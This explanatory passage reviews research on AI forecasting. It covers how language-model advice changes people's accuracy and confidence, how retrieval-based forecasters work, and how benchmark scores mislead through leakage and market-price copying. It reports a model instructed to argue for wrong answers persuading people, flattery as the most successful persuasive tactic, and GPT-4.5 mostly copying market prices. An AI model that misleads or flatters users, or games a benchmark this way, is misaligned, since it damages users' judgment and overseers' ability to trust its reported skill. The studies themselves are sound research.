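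*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested the second of these abilities. The researchers gave 192 people four two-option questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a probability, then questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and gave a new probability. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's direct answer, which they call its guess, was right for exactly three of each person's four. Participants knew only that it was correct most of the time.

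The conversations raised people's accuracy from 56.2% to 69.0% in the researchers' statistical model (from 55% to 71% in the raw figures for all participants). But people also moved towards the language model's guess when it was wrong. The researchers measured this movement in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p. On this scale 50% is 0, 73% is about 1 and 88% is about 2. Log-odds suit changes of mind because going from 98% to 99% takes more evidence than going from 50% to 51%, and the scale counts it as a larger change.

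On average, people moved 1.51 in log-odds towards the guess when it was right and 0.80 when it was wrong. Someone who started at 50% would therefore end up 82% confident in the right answer if the guess was right, or 69% confident in the wrong answer if it was wrong.

People could tell to some extent when the model was right and when it was wrong, sometimes through their own reasoning. When the model's guess was wrong, they gave the right answer in 72 of 192 cases (38%), which is worse than tossing a coin. In 40 of those 72, they had caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several of its replies. In another 20, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation and argued for it. Over all the questions, people who had talked to the model were right 71% of the time, so they would have done better to copy the model's own guesses, which were right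 75% of the time.

Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. This made them more accurate where the guess was wrong, and overall they moved less towards the guess than the other participants did (1.07 against 1.60). But their accuracy across all questions was not significantly higher.

Giving people time to check didn't solve the problem either. In a further study, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 such questions. For each question, the freelancers read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. They were right 73% to 74% of the time, and GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. After their research, they were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong.

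None of these were forecasts, but as in forecasting, the person doesn't know the answer and has to judge a source that might. The conversation study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without a model, so reconsidering alone could explain some of the improvement.

*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) did include such a group. Participants answered yes-or-no reasoning questions, stated how likely they were to be right, and could then revise. Some revised with no help, some saw a model's answer, and some saw the answer along with the model's stated confidence. Seeing the model's answer raised accuracy by 5.6 to 7 percentage points compared with revising alone.

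Participants' confidence rose more than their accuracy. At the start, they overestimated their accuracy by about 4 points. Seeing the model's answer added 4.2 points to that gap, and seeing its confidence as well added 7.6. The gains in accuracy went entirely to people who had been relatively unsure. When the model's stated confidence was only 80% to 90%, its answers didn't make people more accurate but still made them more overconfident. This overconfidence harms people who stake more money or effort on a judgment when they feel surer of it.

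Overconfidence of this kind would fit what happened to Ming's group of confirmers. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment in which an AI system advised people on whether someone was over or under 21, points to a possible mechanism. It suggests that people change their minds slowly and respond to such advice according to whether it agrees with what they already thought, rather than treating it as evidence of a given strength. Someone who consults a model mainly to check a hunch may therefore become more confident when it agrees but lose little confidence when it disagrees.

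### The same model, arguing both ways

In these studies the model was meant to give correct answers. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, also tested what happens when a model argues for wrong ones. (Schoenegger, who led the 991-person experiment, was one of the lead researchers, and the paper first circulated as *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*.) In February 2025 they recruited 1,242 Americans for a quiz of ten two-option questions, with bonuses for the best scores. A random fifth of the quiz-takers worked alone. The rest chatted on each question with a partner, either another participant with a bonus for persuading them or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers randomly assigned the partner to argue for the right or wrong answer on each question. Quiz-takers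 knew only that their partner might be a human or an AI, and might or might not be helpful.

| | Accuracy | Change from working alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working alone | 70.2% | – |
| Claude arguing for the right answer | 82.4% | +12.2 points |
| Claude arguing for the wrong answer | 55.1% | −15.1 points |
| Human arguing for the right answer | 78.0% | +7.8 points |
| Human arguing for the wrong answer | 62.4% | −7.8 points |

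About a third of the questions were forecasts about the next two weeks, such as whether the S&P 500 would close higher or whether it would rain in Phoenix. Nobody knew the answers yet, so the researchers gave persuaders the trend over the previous two weeks and treated it as the right answer when instructing them. The trend was correct for 14 of these 18 questions. The researchers scored accuracy against what actually happened.

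Without the forecasts, the effects of Claude's arguments grow to about +14 and −19 points. By subtraction, the effects on the forecasts alone must have been roughly +9 and −7 points. The forecast effects are smaller partly because a persuader following a misleading trend would sometimes push people the wrong way while trying to help, and the right way while trying to harm. Still, a model with only a recent trend to go on could make people noticeably better or worse at forecasting, depending on a single word in its instructions.

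The quiz-takers could partly tell whether Claude was helping or misleading them. They went along with it 89% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 46% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. Over the ten questions they grew more resistant to its false arguments, but not to its true ones. However, many of the questions gave them some way to judge the answer themselves. One asked whether the first person on the moon was Neil Armstrong or Lassie Armstrong. People who stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it recognized that it was wrong from what they already knew, and they were less likely to follow it afterwards.

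Their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Across the true and false arguments, people paired with Claude were right about 69% of the time, much like people working alone, but their average confidence was 79%, against 67% for people alone. If the researchers had measured only how sure people felt, they would have concluded that Claude was a great help. They could tell help from harm because they had the answers or, for the forecasts, waited two weeks to see the outcomes.

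### What people learn without the answers

Users too need to know the right answers to learn whether an assistant deserves their trust. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments on this. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first four discussions, the adviser always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for a wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it disagreed with every participant, and the researchers recorded whether they gave in.

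When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. When they never learned the answers, they followed the helpful model 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, even though the helpful model was always right and the unhelpful one was always wrong.

Feedback also had limits. The first experiment ended with a question that each person had been especially unsure about. On that question, 61% were persuaded by a model they had just seen proved wrong four times in a row. When the model had instead been right four times and then argued for something false, it persuaded people 96% of the time.

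In that experiment, models persuaded people of false answers about as often as true ones, whereas in the quiz, Claude persuaded people of true answers far more often. The most likely reason is that the quiz-takers already knew a good deal, scoring 70% on their own, while the participants in this experiment started at 49%, no better than guessing. Over the four experiments, Jones and colleagues found that true arguments were more persuasive than false ones only when people were already very confident in their position.

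The researchers say that quick, clear feedback is rare outside the laboratory. Financial or career advice may take years to prove right or wrong, and even then other causes make the result hard to interpret. They note that feedback on interpersonal and political matters may never come. In their conversations, the persuasive tactic most closely associated with success was flattery, which is hard to recognise as a tactic when the subject is your own values and there is no answer to check it against.

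## How do retrieval-augmented forecasting systems work, and how accurate are they?

The assistant in the 991-person experiment had no access to the news. In retrieval-augmented forecasting, a language model searches for current documents on the question and reads them before making a forecast, without a person's help. In early 2024, a leading system was still less accurate than the combined forecast of an ordinary online crowd. By the autumn of 2026, the best systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters, which leaves much less for a person to contribute.

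### One question through the 2024 system

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system whose design is still recognisable in current ones. The paper includes the system's main prompts, so we can follow a question through it. One example was "Will Kevin McCarthy resign from the House by Nov 30?" McCarthy had recently lost his post as Speaker of the US House of Representatives and had hinted that he wanted to leave.

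This was a backtest, so the researchers had to simulate the date of each forecast. They used up to five dates per question, spaced more closely near the opening. For a question open for 70 days, the dates fall on about days 2, 5, 13, 30 and 69. The McCarthy example comes from the last date, shortly before the deadline.

GPT-4 began by writing short search queries in response to two prompts. One prompt simply requested queries. The other told the model to break the question into sub-questions first, which widens the search: for an election, the direct route leads to polls, while sub-questions also lead to campaign finances and the state of the economy. The system sent the queries to two news services, Google News and NewsCatcher, and took up to ten articles per query from each. It accepted only articles published between the question's opening and the simulated date. (Date limits like this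 can leak.)

A search this broad returns many irrelevant articles. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, rated each article's relevance from 1 to 6 based on its title and first 250 words, and the system dropped everything rated 3 or below. Reading only the openings saved about 70% of the cost but made the filter fairly rough. Measured against GPT-4's ratings of the full texts, it caught 73% of the relevant articles, and about a third of the articles it kept were irrelevant.

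GPT-3.5 then summarized each remaining article in at most 100 words, with the forecasting question in the prompt to help it keep the useful details. The system gave the 15 most relevant summaries to the models that made the forecasts. Their prompt set out fixed steps: restate the question, list reasons for "no" and for "yes" with the strength of each, weigh them, give a first probability, check it for over- or underconfidence and against past frequencies, and give a final probability.

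One model estimated a 20% chance that McCarthy would resign in time. Its strong reasons for "no" were that he hadn't decided and that nobody had reported a definite plan to resign. Its reasons for "yes" were moderate or weak. Some of the articles it had received were published on November 30 and reported that McCarthy had still made no announcement. The human crowd's forecast had dropped to 1%. McCarthy did not resign in time, so the model's squared error was 0.04 and the crowd's was 0.0001.

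The system made six such forecasts for every question. Three came from the November 2023 version of GPT-4, each with a different prompt, and three from an older GPT-4 that the researchers had trained further. The system then halved the weight of the forecast furthest from the median, shared the removed weight equally among the other five, and took the weighted average. If the six were 5%, 8%, 10%, 10%, 12% and 20%, the result would be 9.9%, compared with a plain average of 10.8%. On the questions the researchers used for tuning, this improved the Brier score only from 0.168 to 0.165. Giving all six arguments to another model and having it produce the final forecast made the score slightly worse.

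### Training on forecasts that beat the crowd

The further training, known as fine-tuning, used examples the system had generated itself. Halawi and colleagues ran the system on older questions, varying the articles, prompts and models, and collected 73,632 pieces of reasoning, each ending in a probability. They kept those whose probability had a better Brier score than the crowd's on the same question.

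That rule alone would have rewarded overconfidence. If the crowd says 70% and the event happens, every forecast above 70% beats the crowd, and 100% beats it by the most. The researchers therefore discarded any forecast more than 15 points away from the crowd's, and averaged each remaining forecast with the crowd's before training on it. In this example, a forecast of 80% would become a training target of 75%.

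This left 13,253 examples, but the budget covered only the 6,000 most recent. The researchers removed the step-by-step instructions from the examples so that the model would learn which kind of reasoning suits which question. The procedure also trained the model to stay close to the crowd's forecasts, since no training target could differ from them by more than 7.5 points.

### How close it came

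The test set contained 914 yes-or-no questions from five forecasting platforms. All the questions opened after the models' training data ended. The researchers used each platform's running aggregate or market price as the crowd's forecast.

| Forecasts included | System | Crowd | Blend of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.179 | 0.149 | 0.146 |
| Crowd between 30% and 70% | 0.238 | 0.240 | 0.233 |
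| First three dates only | 0.186 | 0.162 | 0.159 |
| At least five relevant articles | 0.175 | 0.142 | 0.140 |
| All three conditions together | 0.240 | 0.247 | 0.237 |

(The blend gives the crowd four times the system's weight in the first row and equal weight in the others.)

Halawi and colleagues' system beat the crowd when the crowd was unsure, and by a little more when the question had also opened recently and there was plenty of news about it. They had chosen these conditions beforehand on separate questions, so they didn't pick them to fit the results. But nobody knew much in these cases. The system's winning Brier score was 0.240, where lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

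The crowd's overall lead came from the other half of the forecasts, where the crowd was confident. By subtraction, the system must have scored roughly 0.12 on those and the crowd roughly 0.05. The McCarthy case is typical, because the system rarely gave very low probabilities even when the evidence was decisive. The researchers suspect that safety training made the models hedge.

Reading the news made the biggest difference. Without the fine-tuned model, the system's score worsened from 0.179 to 0.186. Without news as well, it worsened to 0.206, almost the same as the 0.208 that the best of 14 models had scored with only a simple prompt. This suggests that the system's reasoning prompts, which the researchers had chosen from 15 candidates, helped very little.

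The scores also reveal how far the system and the crowd made the same mistakes. In the overall blend, the error is 0.8 times the crowd's plus 0.2 times the system's. Squaring and averaging gives

0.64 × 0.149 + 0.04 × 0.179 + 0.32 × C = 0.146

where C is the average product of the two errors. So C is about 0.136, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.83 (measured around zero instead of around the average error). With that much overlap, the system could improve on the crowd only slightly.

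### From one model to many

A few months earlier, Schoenegger and Park (2023), in *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, had entered GPT-4 without a retrieval system in a Metaculus tournament that ran from July to October 2023. On 23 yes-or-no questions, it scored 0.20, against 0.07 for the median human forecast. GPT-4 was on the right side of 50% for 16 questions and the crowd for 22, even though the prompts for some questions included the crowd's forecast.

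Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, then tested whether combining forecasts from several models made them more accurate. They used 31 questions from the next tournament, which ran from October 2023 to January 2024, and twelve models from companies in six countries. They asked each model every question three times and took the median of all the answers to each question. This ensemble scored 0.20 and the human crowd 0.19, a difference that chance could easily explain.

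The gap narrowed because the human score worsened from 0.07 to 0.19, presumably because the second set of events was harder to predict. The machines scored 0.20 in both tournaments, so the smaller gap doesn't show that pooling helped. GPT-4 alone scored 0.15 on the second set, better than the full ensemble, so the weaker models may have made the median forecast worse. With only 31 questions, it is hard to be sure of any of this. The researchers' test of whether the two crowds were equally good could rule out only differences larger than 0.081, which is more than twice the 0.030 gap between Halawi and colleagues' system and its crowd.

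The models in the ensemble also tended to give "yes" too high a probability. Their average forecast was 57%, but only 45% of the events happened. Taking the median of their forecasts can't remove a bias that most of the models share.

Later developers used outcome-based training, in which a model writes many forecasts on questions that have since resolved, a scoring rule grades each one against what happened, and the training makes the reasoning behind the better forecasts more likely to recur. This method doesn't use the human crowd's forecasts, so the model has no built-in reason to stay close to them. But single outcomes depend heavily on luck, so the method needs a great many questions. In December 2025, Chandak and colleagues used it to train OpenForecaster, a small model with downloadable weights. This training has brought small models near the level of much larger ones, though not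 up to the best models of their time.

The top-ranked system on ForecastBench in July 2026, from the company Cassi AI, looks much like the 2024 design. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, it generates sub-questions and search queries, retrieves current material, filters it for relevance and recency, and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then analyses their reasoning and produces the final forecast, a step similar to one that didn't help in 2024.

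If the design has changed so little, most of the progress probably comes from better models. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) puts general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind the specialised systems. Better models also make the research step far more thorough. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter by the forecaster Robert de Neufville, gives examples from Preseen, a forecasting company he works with. For one question, Preseen's system interpreted Amharic election results in Ethiopian electoral board documents, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans.

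### Where things stand

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the leading systems were likely as accurate as superforecasters, based on a statistical test that found no significant difference between them. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. The data are therefore compatible with equal accuracy but do not show it. The superforecasters also made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate how they would have done on later questions, and it warns that this extrapolation gets less reliable with time.

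ForecastBench uses two kinds of question. Some are generated automatically from data series such as share prices, and the systems had caught up with the superforecasters on these by May. The others come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and often concern one-off events. In July, Cassi's system became the first named entry to rank above the superforecasters' median on these as well. However, entrants are given the market price with these questions, and according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), none had clearly beaten that price by August.

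On September 5, 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a four-month contest with hundreds of entrants. No AI had won it before. The questions included the price of Brent crude and whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. According to an *Economist* article in the Hindustan Times, the winner was Jeffrey Liang of Texas, who had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his system. It beat entries from four startups that had together raised more than $15 million.

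A cup is only a rough test of who forecasts best, though, because the humans who enter are not necessarily the world's best. Forecasters also earn the most points by staying closest to the truth for longest, which presumably favours software that can follow every question continuously. De Neufville, whose company came third in the spring edition, compares such results to exhibition matches.

Metaculus also compares bots with people more directly, by having teams of ten Pro Forecasters and the ten best bots answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcomes. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

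| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Statistically clear lead for the Pros? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 (January 7 to April 15) | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability for the actual outcome divided by the Pros' probability for it. A score of −20 means that the bots' probability was typically about 18% lower than the Pros'. At −0.26, it was about 0.3% lower.

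The latest figure comes from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, which Metaculus published on December 1. The Pros have still never lost, but the summer result does not show which side is better. Its p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of about six points either way, which rules out a gap like those of early 2025 but not a modest lead for either side.

Individually, four of the ten Pros finished ahead of every bot in the summer, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. A bot team's score depends heavily on which bots are included. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, so most bots still forecast much worse than the Pros.

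ForecastBench compares single systems with a superforecaster median from 2024, the cup compares them with whoever enters, and the Metaculus series compares a team of bots with a team of experts. In all three, by mid-2026 the best systems had come close to the best people on questions that resolve within months, but none had clearly surpassed them. This finding does not cover questions that resolve later or never.

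A new comparison with superforecasters would help. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to collect more of their predictions in autumn 2026, but as of early December it appears to have published no results. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) argues that another round like the last would also go out of date. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has a financial interest in the result.

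Some developers cite their profits as evidence of accuracy instead. One of Preseen's founders turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. But people are more likely to hear about traders who win than traders who lose, and Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, concedes that luck could explain at least one of the stock-market records founders describe.

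### What a person still adds

A person doesn't become useless on the day a machine draws level. If two forecasters have the same average squared error S, and their errors have a correlation of r, then the average of their forecasts has an error of

S(1 + r)/2

With the correlation of 0.83 from Halawi and colleagues' results, that is about 8% better than either alone.

Blending stops helping once one forecaster is far enough ahead. The weaker forecaster should get some weight only while the stronger one's typical error (the square root of its Brier score) is more than r times the weaker one's. If a human crowd scores 0.149 and the correlation r stays at 0.83, blending can beat both forecasters only while the machine scores between about 0.103 and 0.215. Above that range the machine can't improve on the crowd, and below it the crowd can't improve on the machine. Halawi and colleagues' system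 without news, at 0.206, was only just inside the range, and blending it with the crowd didn't help. These figures only illustrate the pattern, because the correlation would probably change as machines improve.

The comparison with chess that Schoenegger and colleagues drew in their paper on the 991-person experiment fits this pattern. In that comparison, a human partner made the key difference only between 1994 and 2004. If forecasting follows the same course, the 2023 experiment took place near the start of such a period, and the 2026 results put us somewhere in the middle.

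The comparison with chess is imperfect because both chess players can see the whole board, while a forecaster may know something that no search will find. Someone who talked to the rail workers this morning can have a better idea than any model of whether the strike will end by Friday. According to the *Economist* article, people are likely to keep this advantage in gathering information from the real world, even as machines get better at combining it.

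Good Judgment claims that its Superforecasters have a different advantage: they are steadier. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, market prices shifted to imply that the US central bank had finished raising interest rates. Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right. An AI system that relies on market prices would have shifted with the markets. This is a single case, chosen by a company with a product to sell, but it illustrates a kind of error that a person could correct.

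A person who can improve a forecast need not make the final one. In a second experiment, which used the same questions as the twelve-model ensemble, the researchers showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the human crowd's median forecast and let them revise their own. GPT-4 improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2 from 0.22 to 0.15. Averaging each model's first forecast with the human median worked better, scoring 0.13 and 0.14. Like the people in the advice experiments, the models didn't use a second opinion as well as they could have. If accuracy is all that matters, a formula may combine human and model forecasts better than either a person or a model can.

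Professionals still work alongside these systems. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the British startup Mantic, treats the company's AI as another professional who helps improve the forecasts. De Neufville thinks the open question is how much supervision the systems still need. They cannot open some web pages that people can read, and they sometimes misapply probability, give their own reasoning too much weight or miss connections. De Neufville says human forecasters make most of these mistakes too. The supervisors may not be needed for long. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026), a founder of the company FutureSearch says its in-house superforecaster is aware that "he's not secure in his job" in the medium term.

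Cost also discourages human checking. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from FutureSearch takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. A company with fifty questions will not pay people to check every answer if that improves the score by only a percent or two.

People still decide what to ask and what to do with the answer. De Neufville argues that a probability alone has never been much use to a decision-maker, who also needs to know why something is likely and what would change that likelihood. A system that answers follow-up questions can help with that. Some systems can now also propose their own questions, so choosing what to ask can be partly automated too.

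For a question like the price of oil in December, calling a leading system an "aid" now overstates the human's role. Someone who consults the system and overrules it needs a specific reason, such as a fact the system couldn't have found. "Aid" is still accurate when the forecast is one input to a decision that belongs to the person, such as whether to lend money to a brother who will probably repay it late.

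ForecastBench, the cup and the Metaculus series all score systems working alone, so none of them measures how well today's systems serve as aids.

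## How can a good forecasting score mislead?

Forecasting scores can overstate a system's skill even when it works alone. The system may have already seen the answer or copied someone else's good forecast, and the people it is compared with may have answered different questions two years earlier. Any argument that forecasting skill justifies trust on other matters depends on that skill being real.

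### Search engines and later news

Researchers who backtest a system that reads the news usually tell a search engine to return only pages from before the forecast date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this method on 393 resolved Metaculus questions in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. They set Google's date filter to the day each question opened and collected about 100 pages per question. A language model then rated each page for later information. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained a major clue from after the cutoff. For 41%, at least one page gave the answer outright. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

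One question from November 2021 was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The search results included a missile database first published in 2017 but updated through 2023. They also included a 2016 article whose text contained no later information but whose list of related stories mentioned a launch in December 2023. For another question, a page that gave 2020 as its last update reported that Finland joined NATO in 2023. An omission can also leak the answer. A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran that runs to 2025 and mentions no war lets a model infer that there was no war by 2024.

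El Lahib and colleagues then measured the effect of leaks on 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with clean pages, and 0.108 with only the pages that leaked a major clue or the answer. Nearly all the apparent benefit of searching therefore came from leaks. The effect is probably smaller in an ordinary backtest, because the researchers picked questions with at least one page that gave the answer and removed the dozens of clean pages that would normally appear alongside it.

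Some leaks are much harder to filter out. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched for "wuhan", limiting the results to pages from before December 2018, and pages about the city's Institute of Virology ranked high. The pages may be old, but their current ranking probably reflects the pandemic.

Even the choice of questions can reveal outcomes. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, and a researcher uses the question in a 2025 backtest. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question can only have resolved by then if the answer is no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in the dataset Halawi and colleagues used for their 2024 system had resolved early in this way.

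### Why a model can't ignore what it knows

A model's training data can also contain the outcome. An obvious remedy is to tell the model to use only what was known on a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tried this with nine models and a cutoff of January 1, 2023. About 200 of their questions had resolved before any of the models' training data ended, and about 275 resolved after all of it ended. Without the instruction, the models did much better on the older questions. The instruction removed 48% of that gap and left 52%. (The 52% is a share of the original gap, not a 52% difference in Brier scores.)

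The models' written reasoning gave little sign of this. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, about 98% of it contained no forbidden later information. Models trained specifically to reason had slightly less of this information in their reasoning than the others, but their remaining gap was larger, at 0.097 against 0.067.

The newer questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204. On questions too recent for either model's training data, GPT-5.1 was slightly better.

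Some of DeepSeek's advantage could have come from fresher background knowledge instead of the outcomes themselves. Auditors often look for leakage by checking whether a model does better on events from before its training cutoff. But a gap in scores can appear without leakage, because a model's training data is naturally more informative about the month after its cutoff than about the following year. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after their cutoffs, and four still did significantly better on the earlier questions. They also prove that the absence of a gap doesn't rule leakage out.

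They also explain why a faint trace of the answer is enough to distort a score. Suppose leaked information moves a forecast a fraction w of the way towards the outcome. The remaining error is (1 − w) times the original, so the squared error falls by a fraction

1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w)

If leaked information moves a forecast halfway toward the actual outcome, it removes 75% of the squared error. For example, if the forecast without the leak was 40% and the event happened, moving it to 70% cuts the squared error from 0.36 to 0.09. If the forecast was already 95%, there was almost no error to remove. Leakage therefore inflates scores most on surprising outcomes, where a good forecast looks most impressive.

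Zhang and Stadie tested this by training two copies of a model on the same news-style documents, except that only one copy's documents stated the outcomes. One such document per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 improved it by 0.063. On the hardest fifth of the questions, 64 documents improved it by 0.128.

### Two claims to match the best humans

*Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, September 2024) reported that a bot built on GPT-4o had matched the Metaculus crowd on 177 past questions. The bot's forecasts were on the right side of 50% for 87.7% of the questions and the crowd's for 87.0%, a difference of about one question. This measure also treats forecasts of 51% and 99% the same, so it shows little about how good the probabilities were.

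The bot relied on date-restricted search. Phan and colleagues added a filter for articles with later information, but Paleka and colleagues point out that such filters miss some. They also got a version of GPT-4o to describe a meeting that took place in November 2023, after its official October cutoff, though they concede that it could have guessed the date from earlier reports. Nobody has shown whether leakage helped the bot, or by how much. But the margin was only one question, so leaked answers to two would be enough to reverse the order. FutureSearch, a rival forecasting company, objected to this kind of claim within days in *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* (nikos, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2024). The post opens by disclosing the company's conflict of interest.

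The case for the AIA Forecaster, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, is much stronger. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) report a Brier score of 0.1076 on 498 ForecastBench questions, against 0.1110 for superforecasters, a difference that chance could explain. This was also a backtest, but the researchers had a language model flag suspicious search results, checked 502 results by hand, and estimated that 1.65% of all results leaked. Stadie also co-wrote the 2026 paper on leakage.

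The 1.65% estimate looks a little low. The hand check found leaks in 16 of the 81 flagged results (about 20%) and 9 of the 421 unflagged ones (about 2.1%). The overall rate should therefore be at least 2.1%, however the two groups are weighted, unless the researchers counted results differently in the two calculations.

A small percentage of leaking results can also affect a much larger percentage of questions, because a system runs many searches for each question. When Alur and colleagues ran their system with gpt-oss-120b on a separate set of market questions, it got the best score of any model they tried, 0.1076. They called the score "a mirage" after finding that 17% of the system's news queries had leaked, affecting 57% of the benchmark questions.

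They ran two further checks on their main system without its final adjustments. Removing every flagged result changed the Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. Replacing the forecast with 50% on any question with five or more flags changed the score to 0.1166. These results are reassuring, but the checks can't correct for leaks that the judging model missed.

The best evidence comes from the live test in August 2025, when Alur and colleagues ran the system on prediction markets that were still open. By August 26, 64 of them had closed. The system scored 0.1002 on these and the market price scored 0.1111, but 64 questions are too few to show which was more accurate. This result makes it unlikely that leakage explains most of the system's skill. However, no superforecasters took part, so the claim that the system equals them still rests on the backtest.

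### Copying the market price

ForecastBench's open questions prevent leakage, but entrants on its main leaderboard can still copy a market's forecast. They receive a market price with half of the questions, which is about ten days old when forecasts are due, and they can submit it as their own forecast. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in October 2025 that GPT-4.5, then the leading model, was doing almost exactly that. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, and 26 of 122 matched them exactly.

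In August 2026, Dominus, a pseudonymous writer who published the code for the analysis, calculated what pure copying would score. ForecastBench reports results on a scale called the Brier Index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √B)

Here B is a Brier score adjusted for the difficulty of the questions. Perfect forecasts score 100, and always saying 50% scores 50. The market price on the due date has an average Brier score of 0.0769. Entrants see an older price, which is worse by 0.0076, so an entrant who copies it has a B of about 0.0845 and a score of 70.93. The superforecasters had 75.6 at the time and Cassi AI's system had 76.6, but 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no better than copying the price would.

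Access to the market price can give a weak forecaster a decent score. ForecastBench runs its own simple models with and without the price, and their median score rises from 51.5 to 68.1 when they have it. Alur and colleagues noticed something similar in the benchmark's original results, which used a measure where lower is better. On 76 market questions, the best overall model scored 0.109, worse than the 0.096 scored by the price in its prompt alone.

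Dominus also tested 527 entries individually. 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better after correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because an entry with no real advantage will still appear to beat the market 2.5% of the time. About 90 entries had results compatible with no difference from the market, so luck alone should have produced about two apparent winners. Before correction, only Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) appeared to beat the market. Dominus argues that their uncorrected results still deserve some weight because other people had already singled out both for attention.

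The post by Bastani and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute confirms the design that Dominus describes, including the age of the price and the use of market accuracy to set difficulty. The count of 442 is Dominus's own. The post says that entries are compared with the price entrants saw, but its method uses the price on the due date, which is about ten days more recent. Someone who copied the older price would score 0.0076 worse than this benchmark on average and could end up among the 442. The 204 of 273 is therefore a better guide to how many entries add nothing to the information they receive.

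Copying a good market price is a sensible way for an assistant to be accurate, but its score then mostly measures the market's skill and gives no reason to expect good forecasts where there is no market. Questions of value have no market price to copy, though an assistant can copy its user's opinions instead.

### Human forecasts from 2024

The superforecasters on ForecastBench are 39 people who made all their forecasts on July 21, 2024. GPT-4.5 answered none of the same questions, so the comparison of their accuracy is indirect and relies on other models that entered the benchmark in between.

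Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* collects objections from a survey of superforecasters in early 2026. They said that many questions concern sports, weather and financial data, where software has an advantage because it can gather more data, and that new systems enter every two weeks, so one will eventually pass the human score by luck. These points are reasonable, although Good Judgment has a commercial interest. The Forecasting Research Institute warns about extrapolating from 2024 and cautions that the rankings may shift as more questions resolve. It also says the results are more consistent with humans and AI being equally accurate than with AI being ahead.

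Dominus tested one version of the objection, that the superforecasters had an unusual mix of easy and hard market questions. Adjusting for the mix changed their lead over the market only from 0.0173 to 0.0179. We can't infer from this how superforecasters would do in 2026, when they can use language models themselves.

The superforecasters' published score fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed. The score fell because the index includes the average difficulty of all the market questions, and newer questions were harder. This doesn't affect the ranking on any one day, but on a chart of the scores, the superforecasters would appear to be getting worse.

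### When more news makes a forecast worse

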